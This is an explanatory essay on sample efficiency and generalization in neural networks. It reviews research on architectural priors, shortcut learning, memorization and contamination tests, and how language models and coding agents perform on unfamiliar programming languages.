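A network can need a great deal of data even though it can represent the right rule. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves this for two common designs. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in a picture, so whatever it learns about one corner also applies to the others. A fully connected network has a separate weight for every link between an input and a unit in its first layer. It is more general, because a wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal.

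In Li and colleagues' main task, a network is given a list of random numbers and must decide whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. A suitable convolutional network can learn this to a given accuracy from a fixed number of examples, however long the list is. For fully connected networks trained by standard methods, the minimum number of examples grows with the square of the list's length, so a list twice as long requires at least four times as many examples.

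The reason is a symmetry in the training. A fully connected network starts from random weights that favour no direction, and the standard updates preserve this. If someone rotated every input, making each number a mixture of the original ones, the network would learn just as well, so it cannot use the fact that the numbers come in an orderly list. In effect, it has to learn the task together with every rotated version of it, and the number of independent ways to rotate a list grows with the square of its length.

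In a less artificial example from Zhang and colleagues, a fully connected network with 1.7 million weights, slightly more than Inception had, also fitted CIFAR10's true training labels perfectly. But it classified only about 52% of the test pictures correctly, while Inception classified 86% correctly under the same conditions. Inception's better prior made a large difference to what it learned from the same data.

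Li and colleagues' theorem partly supports the view that needing vast training data shows only that a system is expensive to train. It implies that needing much more data does not show that a learner cannot represent the right rule. The theorem does not prove that the fully connected network succeeds once it has the minimum number of examples, and it covers only test cases from the training distribution.

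A simpler example in the same paper is more favourable to the deficit view. Each input is a row of zeros with a single 1 or −1, and the answer is the sign of that entry. A fully connected network with the symmetry just described learns nothing about one position from examples with the entry in another. It will be wrong at least a quarter of the time unless it has seen at least half as many examples as there are positions. The argument also implies that if a position never occurs in training, the network can only guess there, no matter how many examples it gets of the others. As the shared-cause claim holds, the missing prior makes the network both need more data and fail on the unseen position, and only training examples that cover that position can repair the failure.

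Convolution removes this weakness by sharing weights across positions. In another of Li and colleagues' tasks, a network must distinguish two adjacent white pixels from two with a gap between them. With 99% confidence, nine examples are enough for a suitable convolutional network to be right at every position, including those it has never seen. For fully connected networks, the minimum number of examples rises with the width of the picture, even with the more adaptive training methods that most developers use. On this task, the network that needs fewer examples also generalizes better, because its prior happens to be correct.

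### A preference for short rules can select a shortcut

A learner can also save data by favouring rules with short descriptions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, show how this can produce good results in distribution and bad ones outside it. They give every rule a description length in some language fixed in advance, in such a way that at most 2^k rules have a length of k bits or less. The learner picks the shortest rule that fits all m examples, which is the principle of minimum description length. The earlier argument about bad rules still works, with each rule's own length replacing the size of the whole set. If the true rule takes k bits, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ

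error rate ≤ (k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to express, a learner that can express million-bit rules but prefers short ones needs only the 70,000 examples calculated earlier, while a learner without that preference might need 69 million. As Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection explains, the first learner needs fewer examples because only a few rules can have short names in any language. The bound therefore holds for any language fixed beforehand, even a perverse one. Real networks may not choose the shortest rule in any particular language, so the theorem describes an idealized learner.

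The shortest rule that fits the training data may be shorter than the true one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a learner that must recognize strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If its training data are all the strings of up to four characters, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that accepts only those two fits the data perfectly, and may well be shorter than a rule that counts. A learner that chose it would wrongly reject 000111. Further training on strings of up to four characters cannot help, because the learner has already seen them all.

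To study this in language models, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of working through a calculation. The full-trace learner writes all its intermediate steps in a single growing text, as chatbots do when they reason, and can look back at this complete record, called a trace. The recursive learner starts a new text for each subproblem, solves it there, and carries only the answer back.

The full-trace learner is more general because, as Yang and colleagues proved, it can imitate the recursive learner by ignoring everything outside the current subproblem. This takes only a fixed number of extra layers and a constant multiple of the weights, so the true rule is at most a constant factor longer for the full-trace learner, plus a fixed amount. By the description-length bound, the same is true of the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy. As in the finite case, greater generality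 therefore adds little to the number of examples that is sufficient when the test cases come from the training distribution.

Their theorem about shortcuts applies when the full-trace learner has found a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. The learner then answers at least one subproblem correctly inside a training trace but wrongly when the same subproblem appears by itself. If it gave the same answers to all these subproblems by themselves, its rule would also work for isolated subproblems and would be shorter than the shortest rule that does, which is a contradiction. The learner therefore fails on a subproblem from its training data because its answer depends on the surrounding trace.

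The experiments used nested arithmetic that keeps only the last digit, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1, which gives 7. Both learners were six-layer networks with about 10 million weights, trained on the same expressions. When the test expressions came from the same source as the training set, the recursive learner needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy, but the full-trace learner caught up and both ended close to perfect. Yang and colleagues then trained both only on calculations whose traces had at most 595 tokens, and tested them on longer ones.

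| Length of test trace, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Recursive learner | Full-trace learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 (in distribution) | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At one and a half to two times the training length, the recursive learner scored 99.6% and the full-trace learner 14.2%, which is not much better than guessing digits. The comparison is uneven, though. A long calculation consists mostly of short subproblems, so the recursive learner was usually working on texts of a familiar length. Its accuracy fell mainly in the longest group of calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. It scored 85% on the calculations in that group without such subproblems. The full-trace learner also had a separate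 learned marker for each position in the text, and it could not learn the later markers from short traces. This, rather than a shortcut, may explain some of its drop in accuracy.

A further experiment by Yang and colleagues addresses that doubt. They built six training sets in which some cue in the full trace always matched the right answer. In one, an intermediate value deep in the calculation equalled the final result. In another, the answer depended on whether the final token was at an odd or even position. They then tested the learners on similar problems in which the cue no longer matched. The full-trace learner, which had scored at least 99.7% in distribution on all six, now scored between 0.3% and 14.7%. Between 70% and 99% of its answers were those the cue predicted, so it had clearly learned the cue. The recursive learner, which had no access to the cues, scored between 86% and 99.7%.

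These results support the narrow form of the no-repair claim. The full-trace learner was already almost perfect on its training distribution, so more examples with the same misleading cue would not have pushed it to change its rule. Different data might have changed it. The theorem no longer guarantees failure if the training set also contains each subproblem by itself, although the learner may still end up with a bad rule for other reasons.

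The shared-cause claim gets much less support. The recursive learner was somewhat more data-efficient, as we would expect if the claim were true, but its in-distribution advantage was temporary, while the gap under the shift was 85 points. No one could have predicted a gap that large from only the number of examples each learner needed. The theory also allows the opposite pattern, since a strong preference for short rules can make a learner very data-efficient and lead it to a shortcut.

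The recursive learner's success also does not establish the broad generality that Amodei expects from varied data. Its guarantee covers only new combinations of subproblems from the training set, not new kinds of subproblem, so a defender of the deficit view could call its success interpolation. The success also depended on the cues being hidden from the learner. Yang and colleagues left out versions of the test in which the recursive learner could have worked out the cue from its own subproblem, because it could then have learned the same shortcut. They could hide the irrelevant parts of a calculation because they knew which parts were relevant. The developers of a general chatbot rarely know that in advance and have to test what their system relies on.

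## How to test for shortcuts

To detect a shortcut, developers need test cases where its answer differs from the intended rule's. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, which showed that it had learned to use position.

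In the training pictures, shape was no better a guide to the answer than position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks in such cases do generalize, but not in the way people intended. This network had found a simple rule rather than memorizing the pictures, and the rule worked on any number of new pictures until the layout changed.

### Why training favours the easiest rule

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. It may help networks on new cases, but *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make them ignore good evidence. Each picture in the study showed a handwritten digit next to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and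 scrambling the photographs barely changed their outputs. Yet one of these designs reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so it could have learned to tell them apart.

In a second experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while several more complicated features were always right. The researchers measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes, which had one piece for the cue and six for each of the other features. The networks scored about 95% on new cases, but fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the researchers scrambled the cue. The networks also scored at least 98% on the training data, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions individually. When the researchers removed the cue and kept the number of examples the same, the networks learned the harder features and scored 100%.

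The networks therefore had enough data to learn the better rule, but an easier rule kept them from learning it. The data were artificial, with cleanly separated features. Shah and colleagues accept that another training method might avoid the problem, although none they tried did.

### The procedure

To test for shortcuts, the tester first lists cues that could produce right answers without the intended skill. For each cue, the tester builds cases in which it points to the wrong answer, and compares the network's score on them with its score on ordinary test data. A large drop suggests that the network relies on the cue. But the new cases may just be harder, so it helps to check whether people also do worse on them. The tester then changes the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the answer, retrains the same kind of network and tests it again. If accuracy recovers, the network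 was able to learn the intended rule, but the original data did not make it do so.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend choosing tests on which most current models struggle. This is sensible for improving the models, but it exaggerates how often they fail. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reviewed commonly used language tests and found 14 pairings of a training set with a shifted test set that were no longer difficult. On each, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points under the shift.

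### Word overlap in language inference

Three studies from 2018 and 2019 illustrate the procedure. The first concerns language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and judges whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered yes whenever the first sentence contained all the words of the second. In MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 pairs, they counted 2,158 pairs that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it.

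"Right for the Wrong Reasons" introduced HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates, to check whether models assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It also tests two narrower versions of this cue. The cue gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong one for the rest. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on ordinary test pairs. On HANS it scored at least 95% where the cue was right but only 4% to 16% where it was wrong, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Online workers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did equally well on both halves, so the cue had not misled them as it had BERT.

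McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, enlarging it by about 8%. After retraining, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. It might only have learned the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some of them withheld. BERT's accuracy still rose from 0% to 100% on cases where the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, though it had trained on none of these. On misleading passive sentences, which were also withheld, it stayed at 0%. On short misleading pairs from another team's test, with comparisons such as "more nasty than", its accuracy rose from 28% to 73%.

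The added examples thus fixed some cases they did not include, but not others. This result fits neither the prediction that new data fix only the cases they include, nor the prediction that a network drops a cue everywhere once the cue stops helping in training.

Larger models improved unevenly. Gupta and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion weights. The best scored 98.9% on the word-overlap part of HANS but only about 70% on the parts for the two narrower cues, where a model that always followed the cue would score 50%. A model with 11 billion weights trained on WANLI, a more carefully made set of sentence pairs, did not show this weakness on any part of HANS.

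### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at each of the other two. They scored each network by the probability that it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

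A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and used only the hospital would have scored 0.861 on the first test, so the 0.931 is less impressive than it looks. On images from a single hospital, where knowing the hospital is no help, the network scored 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Another network could tell images from the two hospitals apart more than 99.9% of the time. A metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image helped reveal the hospital, but cutting it out would not have removed the cue, because most regions of an image were enough by themselves.

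To isolate the effect of the cue, the researchers made five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Score at these hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
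| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With the amount of data fixed, a stronger cue in either direction raised the score on images from the training hospitals and lowered it on images from Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

However, the network trained on the full collection, which had a very strong hospital cue, scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the network trained on the balanced group. The margins of error overlap, but more data probably helped the network read lungs better even though it still used the hospital cue.

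### Texture and shape in photographs

A picture of a cat normally has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22% for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

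The researchers then gave each ImageNet training picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. The number of pictures stayed the same. After training on these pictures, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81% of the time. It also became more accurate on pictures distorted in ways it had not been trained on, such as by added noise or altered contrast. Among the distortions the researchers tried, accuracy failed to improve only for blurring.

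This repair was broader than the one in the HANS experiment, since the network became better at handling changes it had not been trained on. Accuracy on ordinary photographs at first fell from 76% to 60%, but training on both kinds of picture and finishing with the ordinary ones removed that loss.

### Why a changed mix can work where volume fails

Suppose the supermarket chain wants its network to tell organic bananas from ordinary ones. The organic ones have a small sticker, but in 95% of the training photographs the colour of the tray also matches the type of banana. A rule based only on tray colour scores 95% on new photographs from the shops. At a market that uses the opposite trays, the same rule scores 5%, because it is right only where it would have been wrong in the shops.

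If the chain has 10,000 photographs, about 500 are exceptions to the tray rule. If it collects 100 million, about five million are exceptions, and the tray rule is still right 95% of the time. The network can fit the exceptions either by learning to read the sticker or by keeping the tray rule and memorizing them.

Suppose a learner picks whichever of the two options takes fewer bits to write down. Suppose also that the sticker rule takes a million bits more than the tray rule, and that each stored exception takes 20 bits. The tray rule is wrong for 5% of photographs, so with n photographs its exceptions take 0.05 × n × 20 = n bits. If stickers are always clear, the sticker rule has no exceptions. If they are sometimes hard to see, so that the sticker rule is wrong for 10% of photographs, its exceptions take 2n bits.

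| Training photographs | Extra bits for the tray rule | Extra bits for the sticker rule | When the sticker rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray matches in 95%, stickers always clear | n | 1,000,000 | Above 1 million photographs |
| Tray matches in 95%, sticker rule wrong for 10% | n | 1,000,000 + 2n | Never |
| Tray matches in 50%, sticker rule wrong for 10% | 10n | 1,000,000 + 2n | Above 125,000 photographs |

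More data alone can therefore overcome a shortcut if there are some exceptions and the real feature is reliable enough. If the real feature is noisier than the cue, no number of photographs from the same shops will overcome the shortcut, but 125,000 photographs with the trays mixed evenly will. If the tray always matched, there would be no exceptions to store, and more photographs would not help.

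Real networks do not do this sum, and they can use both features at once. But in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple kind of model and found the same pattern in a real network. The network had to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which blond men are rare. Versions large enough to fit the training data perfectly were wrong on more than 60% of the worst-affected group, even though the researchers had given rare groups extra weight in training. The researchers then discarded 96.6% of the portraits, which left equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. A large network trained on the remainder was wrong on only 15.1% of its worst group.

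In practice, accuracy often falls less sharply than from 95% to 5%. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures, and *ExMap* (2024) reports that 95% of the training examples show the bird against a matching background of land or water. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that a network given ordinary training scores 98.1% on average and 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. The network was clearly using the background, but it had also learned a good deal about birds.

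### Shortcuts in recent language models

A language model can learn a shortcut during fine-tuning even after pretraining on trillions of words, where a cue that works in some texts fails in others. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on 21,606 statements of fact, giving each type of fact its own sentence structure. The models then completed 92% to 94% of the statements correctly. When the researchers put the same facts into a structure that belonged to another type, accuracy fell to between 40% and 51%, and the largest model did no better than the smallest.

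The models had already trained on 3 trillion tokens of varied data, but a small, uniform dataset still taught them a shortcut. The researchers had planted an unusually strong cue, but they also found signs of the same problem in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on ordinary instruction data.

Several studies from 2026 ask models whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on this and two similar scenarios, in different wordings. Six of them nearly always followed the short distance, and together got 9 of 108 prompts right. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, and the six switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. The purpose of the trip had some effect, since the six were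 less inclined to walk to a car wash than to a coffee shop at the same distance, but the distance had a larger one. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 prompts right, so language models don't inevitably make this error.

The models seem to have the necessary knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026) reports average accuracy of 40% on questions with an unstated physical requirement like this one, and attributes the errors to a failure to use knowledge in context. Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) supports that explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed all 20 trials when given only the question, but succeeded in 85% of trials when its instructions made it describe the situation and the task before answering. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports similar wrong answers from Gemini and DeepSeek models in July.

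Writing out the reasoning seems to help with other shortcuts too. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the models that answered probability puzzles without writing out their reasoning did worst. Several models also failed a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem, a game show puzzle in which the contestant does better to switch doors. The researchers had changed the puzzle so that switching was wrong, but these models still recommended it.

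Using a larger model is a less dependable remedy. *MedEinst* (2026) altered medical cases so that the usual cue pointed to the wrong diagnosis, and found no meaningful relation between a model's size and its resistance to that cue. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most accurate models on the unaltered cases, was misled by the cue 60.9% of the time.

These models sometimes reason instead of taking shortcuts. A model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo could first identify Norway, or it could jump straight to an answer that often appears near "Oslo". *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports evidence of both processes. Researchers can find the intermediate step represented inside the network when a model reasons, but not when it takes a shortcut. All of these studies predate the leading models of late 2026, and most use questions designed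 to mislead, so their error rates are weak evidence of how models perform in everyday use.

### Data hunger or the make-up of the data

People and animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's recollection of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. A student can pass a multiple-choice exam by learning a chapter by rote. In Dubey and colleagues' game, the players who went straight to the princess were following a cue that had worked in other games. If quick learners also take shortcuts, a shortcut alone doesn't show that a learner needs a lot of data.

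But the reply only partly succeeds, because people resisted the particular cues that misled the networks in the HANS and texture experiments. They did so partly because the researchers chose tasks where the human preference happens to be correct. Someone who always goes by shape would do badly at a task such as sorting fabrics.

The experiments show fairly clearly that the make-up of the training data affects which cues a network relies on. Repainting the photographs and redistributing the pneumonia cases changed those cues without changing the number of examples, and the balanced portraits changed them with a small fraction of the examples. Even if a network had needed only a tenth as much data, that data would still have contained the same misleading cue.

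A defender of the deficit view can reply that children grow up with the same correlations. Nearly every cat they see is covered in cat fur, yet they learn to recognize cats by shape without being shown cats with altered textures. The data therefore explain a shortcut only together with the learner's preferences. This is compatible with the shared-cause claim if people have a better prior, but in Shah and colleagues' experiments the shortcut came from a preference for simple rules, which can reduce the amount of data needed.

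A better argument for the deficit view is that these repairs depended on somebody identifying the cue. Zech and colleagues found that a network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department images from its inpatient images without error. They noticed only after looking through the images themselves that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files had inverted colours. A developer who has not noticed such a difference cannot balance the data for it, and a general-purpose system may rely on many cues that nobody has thought to test.

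## How to test for memorized answers

Critics often say that a model has learned no rule, not even a shortcut, and only repeats answers it has stored. The claim that a model "just memorized the data" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

The narrowest charge of memorization is contamination, meaning that the test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. A broader charge is frequency dependence, meaning that the model does well on common material and badly on rare material, whether or not the test is contaminated. The broadest is that the model only interpolates between training examples. A contaminated model may still reason well enough to have passed without that advantage. Even without contamination, a model may pass only because the questions are all of a common kind.

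### New questions and altered numbers

The simplest test for contamination is to write new questions and compare scores. GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021, so later models may well have trained on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues had people write more than a thousand new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a high probability to the text of the old problems, which suggests that those models had trained on them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

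*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to check, without writing new questions, whether a model was trained on a published test. The order of the questions is usually arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the test should not tend to assign a higher probability to that order than to a shuffled one. If a tester tries 99 shuffles, such a model has only a 1 in 100 chance of assigning the published order a higher probability than every shuffle. The researchers checked four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The method cannot detect questions that entered the training data one at a time or in paraphrase.

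Testers can also alter old questions automatically. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers could change, and generated 50 versions of each. A memorized answer doesn't help once the numbers change. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But GPT-4o only fell from 95.2% to 94.9%. The score of a model that is right 95% of the time typically varies by about two points from one set of 100 questions to another, so that drop could easily be chance. Even when the drop is large, testers need to check whether the new numbers made the arithmetic harder, because that can also lower scores.

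Another version added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's score fell to 63%, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, fell from 95% to 77%. Stored answers don't explain this error well, since the stored answer to the original problem would still have been right. The error looks more like the result of a shortcut, such as using every number in the question. That is arguably worse than contamination, which inflates the score on one test, because a shortcut causes mistakes on real problems. Both models are long out of date, however.

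### Changed conventions

A problem with new numbers can still be solved by the same method. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) went further and changed a convention in each of eleven familiar tasks. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 27 + 62 makes 100 instead of 89. They also asked easy control questions, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20), to check that a model had understood the change.

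GPT-4 was almost perfect at these sums in base 10 and much worse in base 9, even when the researchers told it to write out its steps. Its accuracy showed frequency dependence, since it was higher in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. But GPT-4 did far better than guessing across the changed tasks, so it must have had something more general than a table of sums. People also make more mistakes when a convention changes. Wu and colleagues expect that a competent person with enough time would overcome this, though they did not test people on the same tasks.

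### Common and rare concepts

For *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues measured frequency dependence directly. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as types of animal or aircraft, occurred in five collections of captioned pictures. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models that match pictures to words or generate pictures from them. Performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency:

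accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(frequency)

Suppose b is 10 percentage points. Going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 then adds 10 points, and the next 10 points require another 9,000 examples. This pattern is some of the best evidence that needing a lot of data is linked to doing poorly on unfamiliar material, because a model that learned much of what it knows about a rare aircraft from common ones would have a flatter line.

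This evidence is limited because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. Two variants of the same airliner, for example, are harder to tell apart than a cat and a bus. Udandarao and colleagues found the same pattern after allowing for how closely the test pictures resembled the training pictures, but the concepts could still differ in difficulty. The models were also far smaller than today's and did little reasoning.

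### Rare programming languages

Programming allows a cleaner comparison, since a tester can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use: Brainfuck, Whitespace, Shakespeare, Befunge-98 and Unlambda. Brainfuck, for example, has eight one-character commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. In May 2026, GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. AI companies have no commercial reason to create more training data for the rare languages.

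The benchmark has 80 problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. To count as correct, a program must pass all six tests, which the model never receives. Each prompt included documentation for the language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the best result by any of five models was 9 out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of correcting its program from error messages. No model solved any problem above the easiest level. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 points, which could be chance.

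The project page for the March 2026 version of *EsoLang-Bench* attributes the gap to "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave models the same problems in four of the languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026), leaving out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. This time the models worked as agents that could edit files, run their programs any number of times and submit up to three attempts at each problem.

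| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, best result without these tools | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% | 35.0% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, so the low scores in the earlier test mostly showed how badly it did with little chance to try out its programs, not a limit on what it could do in an unfamiliar language. Letting it try them out seems fairer, since the person who wrote most of the benchmark's reference solutions also had an interpreter, the program that runs the code. The model could not have learned the benchmark's own solutions in training, because the two came out in the same month. It may have trained on other programs in these languages, and Sharma and colleagues do not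 claim otherwise.

The two strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two whole numbers, it first wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. The ban also took away the agents' command line, which may account for part of the drop. GPT-5.4 still solved far more problems than the 5 it had solved in the earlier test.

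These agents succeeded by turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one. A defender of the deficit view could count that against them, but a human programmer who writes a compiler does the same thing, and turning new problems into familiar ones is a large part of what people mean by generalizing. The method also wasn't always necessary, because programs in Whitespace and Shakespeare are often short or orderly enough to write directly.

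The table also casts doubt on scarce training data as the main cause of failure. Brainfuck has by far the most public code of the four languages, yet the agents did worst in it, probably because it is awkward to write. Sharma and Chopra had argued that the languages' difficulty alone should not produce scores near zero, since models solve olympiad mathematics. But they conceded that a proper test would need an invented language and control over how much of it the model trained on. Nobody seems to have run that test on a leading model.

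The weaker agents fit the deficit view better. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 score about the same on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing real bugs in Python projects (76.8% and 78.2%), but in the esoteric languages they averaged 11.3% and 99.7%. An agent can therefore score well on common material and still be unable to cope with unfamiliar material. Written advice on generating code hardly helped the weaker agents. With working helper code that contained no solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64, but Claude Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

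The available scores for newer models cover languages that are less common but commercially useful. *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026) gives the model's average over the 20 languages in OpenAI's new test, which include COBOL and Fortran. According to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*, COBOL supports more than 40% of online banking systems, so the company has good reason to train for it. The score may reflect better training coverage as much as an ability to handle unfamiliar languages.

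Models can also use more tokens when they work in unfamiliar programming languages. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* compared how many tokens five recent models used on problems of similar difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and found large, consistent differences. In unfamiliar languages, the models repeatedly wrote programs that would not compile, and they sometimes worked out a solution in Python first. A shortage of training data may therefore make a strong model slower and more expensive to run without making it fail.

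### What "interpolation" has to mean

GPT-5.4 could already solve every one of these problems in Python, so a critic can still say that it was interpolating. Models almost never interpolate in the geometric sense, because new inputs hardly ever lie inside the convex hull of the training inputs.

To see why, suppose the supermarket chain takes 3,000 unrelated measurements of each of 1,000 bananas. A new banana can lie inside the hull only if it sets no record, which means that none of its measurements is higher or lower than in all the others. On any one measurement, each of the 1,001 bananas is equally likely to be the highest, and equally likely to be the lowest, so the new one sets a record with a probability of 2/1,001. The probability that it sets no record on any of the 3,000 is

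(1 − 2/1,001)^3,000 ≈ 0.0025

or about one in 400. The true probability of lying inside the hull is lower still, because a banana can have unremarkable measurements in an unprecedented combination.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) made the general case in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point will probably fall inside the convex hull of the existing points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. The pixels of real photographs are related to each other, which might have changed the result, so they also tested standard image datasets. New images still lay outside the hull, as did the features that trained networks compute from images, once there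 were enough features.

If "interpolation" means staying inside the convex hull of the training data, the claim that networks only interpolate is false for nearly all of their successes. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that this geometric definition is a poor guide to how well a network generalizes. Success outside the hull doesn't show that networks handle novelty well, since a few odd pixels can put an ordinary picture of a cat outside it.

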